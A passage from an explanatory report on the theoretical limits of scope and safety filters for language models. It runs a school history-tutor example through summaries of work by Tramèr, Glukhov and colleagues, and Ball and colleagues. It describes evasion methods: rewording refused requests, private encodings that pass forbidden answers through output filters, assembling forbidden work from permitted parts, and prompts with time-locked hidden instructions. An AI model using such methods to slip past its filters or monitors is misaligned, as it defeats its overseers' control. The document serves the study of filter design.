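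A scope filter can seldom rely on such a gap. The wheat calculation differs by only a few words from the same calculation about rents, and someone who rewrites a request tries to close whatever gap exists. But a scope filter doesn't have to learn from in-scope examples alone. A developer can add off-scope examples, and an instructed model can read the policy itself. The learnability theorems therefore limit novelty detectors used as scope filters much more than they limit instructed models, except when identical messages need different answers.

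#### Information that a detector throws away

A detector can also fail because its score or features leave out the relevant difference. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 result about detectors that reduce each input to a single score. Unless the score almost always identifies the input exactly, some other source of inputs will produce the same distribution of scores, and no threshold can separate the two sources.

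In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above guessing, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Similarly, a classifier trained to sort history questions by period doesn't need to learn whether a question is really arithmetic. Li, Lu and colleagues don't conclude that OOD detection is inherently hard, since a model that has learned to tell dogs from cats can do it easily.

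When a filter is retrained on recent messages, it may be unclear whether those messages are in scope. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that without labels, a change in familiar inputs can look exactly like the arrival of novel inputs that resemble them. If the history tutor suddenly receives many questions about prices, the class may have started a unit on economic history, or pupils may have found a way to get their maths done. To find out which, someone has to read a sample of the messages or ask the teacher.

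### Robust detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for small perturbations, flagging manipulated requests as suspicious is not much easier than working out what they really are. His detectors assign each input to a known class or reject it. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$.

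One can turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a picture altered by at most $\epsilon/2$, the classifier runs the detector. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and copies that picture's label. The search must succeed because the original is within range. The label must be right because every picture in the search area is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, and the detector makes no undetected mistakes within that distance.

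The search would take too long in practice, but Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detection defences, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. The Mahalanobis detector from 2018, for example, implied at least 81% accuracy under changes of 10/255, while the best classifier reached 59%. Either its developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or they had tested it with attacks that were too weak. Tramèr reports that stronger attacks later broke many of these defences.

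His theorem concerns altered versions of familiar inputs, so it doesn't directly cover novel ones. It does apply to a tutor that can accept a request, refuse it or pass it to a teacher. Suppose its filter never wrongly accepts or refuses a request after up to 20 word edits, though it may pass some to the teacher. One could then build a very slow filter that decides correctly after up to 10 edits and never needs the teacher.

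Word edits are a poor measure of disguise, however, because wrapping a question in a long story may take hundreds of them. If we instead define any two different wordings of the same request as being at distance 1, only the original message lies within distance 1/2, so the theorem guarantees nothing about rewritten versions. Tramèr's result is a good reason to distrust surprisingly strong claims about perturbations, but it doesn't prove that recognising rewritten requests is hard.

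### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter can't reliably judge text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't, in general, block every program with a forbidden effect and no others. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but predicting what programs will do is difficult in practice too.

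Amer and colleagues show that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect output filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text violates the policy. This favours simple scope rules. A history tutor can refuse all computer programs without working out what any of them does, but a general coding assistant that must refuse only harmful programs has to predict what each program will do.

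Glukhov and colleagues also point out that an innocent-looking answer could stand for a forbidden one if the reader knows a private code. They prove that a filter that sees only the answer and must rule out every such possibility can only permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes a model that can carry out any encoding the user describes, and its strict form doesn't cover a filter that also reads the request. The result matters for secrets that someone will go to great trouble to extract, but less for maths homework, which a pupil would probably find easier than the encoding.

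#### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

A filter that judges each answer perfectly can still fail if several permitted answers add up to a forbidden one. Suppose the school lets the tutor explain history but not write assessed essays. A pupil could ask about the causes of a war, its main events and its consequences on three different days, then join the explanations into an essay. Each answer is within the tutor's scope, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no access to the others.

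Glukhov and colleagues argue that defending against such combinations is usually futile, because the filter has no information about the larger task. But they note that the user must know how to fit the parts together, which can be most of the work. For example, every essay is made of letters, but collecting letters doesn't help a pupil write one. A pupil who plans the essay and asks good questions for each part has also done some of the learning the school wanted. The school may therefore need to decide, again as a matter of policy, how much help with an essay is too much.

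### A filter weaker than the model

Operators usually want a filter that uses much less compute than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The result applies to filters that run significantly faster than the model, let ordinary prompts through, and can query the model during training but have no access to its internal workings.

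The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it. The model runs long enough to uncover the message, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof, which looks for hidden instructions in its prompts and follows them, may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that contrived flaws have mattered before. In 2016, thieves exploited an Ethereum contract weakness that had looked artificial and took more than $60 million. That is a fair reason for caution, but their general conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe goes further than the theorem, which does not rule out a good filter for a particular model.

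The theorem also doesn't explain the failures in OffTopicEval. Each model there acted as its own filter, so the filter had as much computing power as the model.

### Worst cases and ordinary error rates

All these theorems describe the worst case. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide a policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, but they stress that this does not imply a minimum average error rate. For example, a filter that failed only on texts longer than a million pages would misjudge infinitely many outputs without any pupil noticing.

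A low average error rate doesn't protect against a pupil who keeps rewording a refused request, though. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary it applies to.

#### A short list of permitted actions

An operator can avoid judging every sentence by letting users choose from a list. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system of approved templates with blanks to fill in. A history tutor might offer six templates, such as explaining the causes of an event or setting a quiz about it, and let pupils fill the blank with any of 200 events in the syllabus. That makes 1,200 combinations, few enough for teachers to check every answer in advance.

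This filter can be complete, but it reduces the tutor to little more than a reference book. The tutor couldn't answer the question about wheat prices unless someone had thought of it beforehand. Replacing the list of events with a free-text box would make the tutor more useful, but the filter would again be incomplete.

The same idea works better for actions than for conversation. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. This result is the theoretical counterpart of the enforced tool limits described earlier, and the monitor doesn't need to understand the request.

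#### Seeing the answer or the model's internal states

Ball and colleagues' main theorem covers filters that read only the prompt. They also prove that some harmful outputs can escape a filter that reads both prompt and answer, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. That second result matters only when harm is hard to recognise, since they note that output filtering is trivial otherwise. The subject of an answer is often obvious. A filter can classify a page of algebra as outside the scope of a history lesson without predicting the algebra's consequences, although the wheat calculation would remain a borderline case.

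Neither Glukhov and colleagues nor Ball and colleagues prove that a filter with access to the model's internal states must fail. The limits of filters such as the probe that Yunis and colleagues tested have to be found by experiment.

#### How many errors are acceptable

Suppose the history tutor receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 are disguised maths questions. A filter that accepts 10% of these lets 20 through. A stricter setting that let only 2 through but refused another 1% of the 9,800 genuine questions would prevent 18 off-scope answers and turn away 98 pupils with history questions. Answering a few maths questions does the school almost no harm, so the looser setting is clearly better.

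The balance would change if a false acceptance could expose another pupil's records, because even one might then be serious. A school could also set separate limits for ordinary use and for testers who read each refusal and try ten times, since a filter that easily meets the first limit may fail the second badly.
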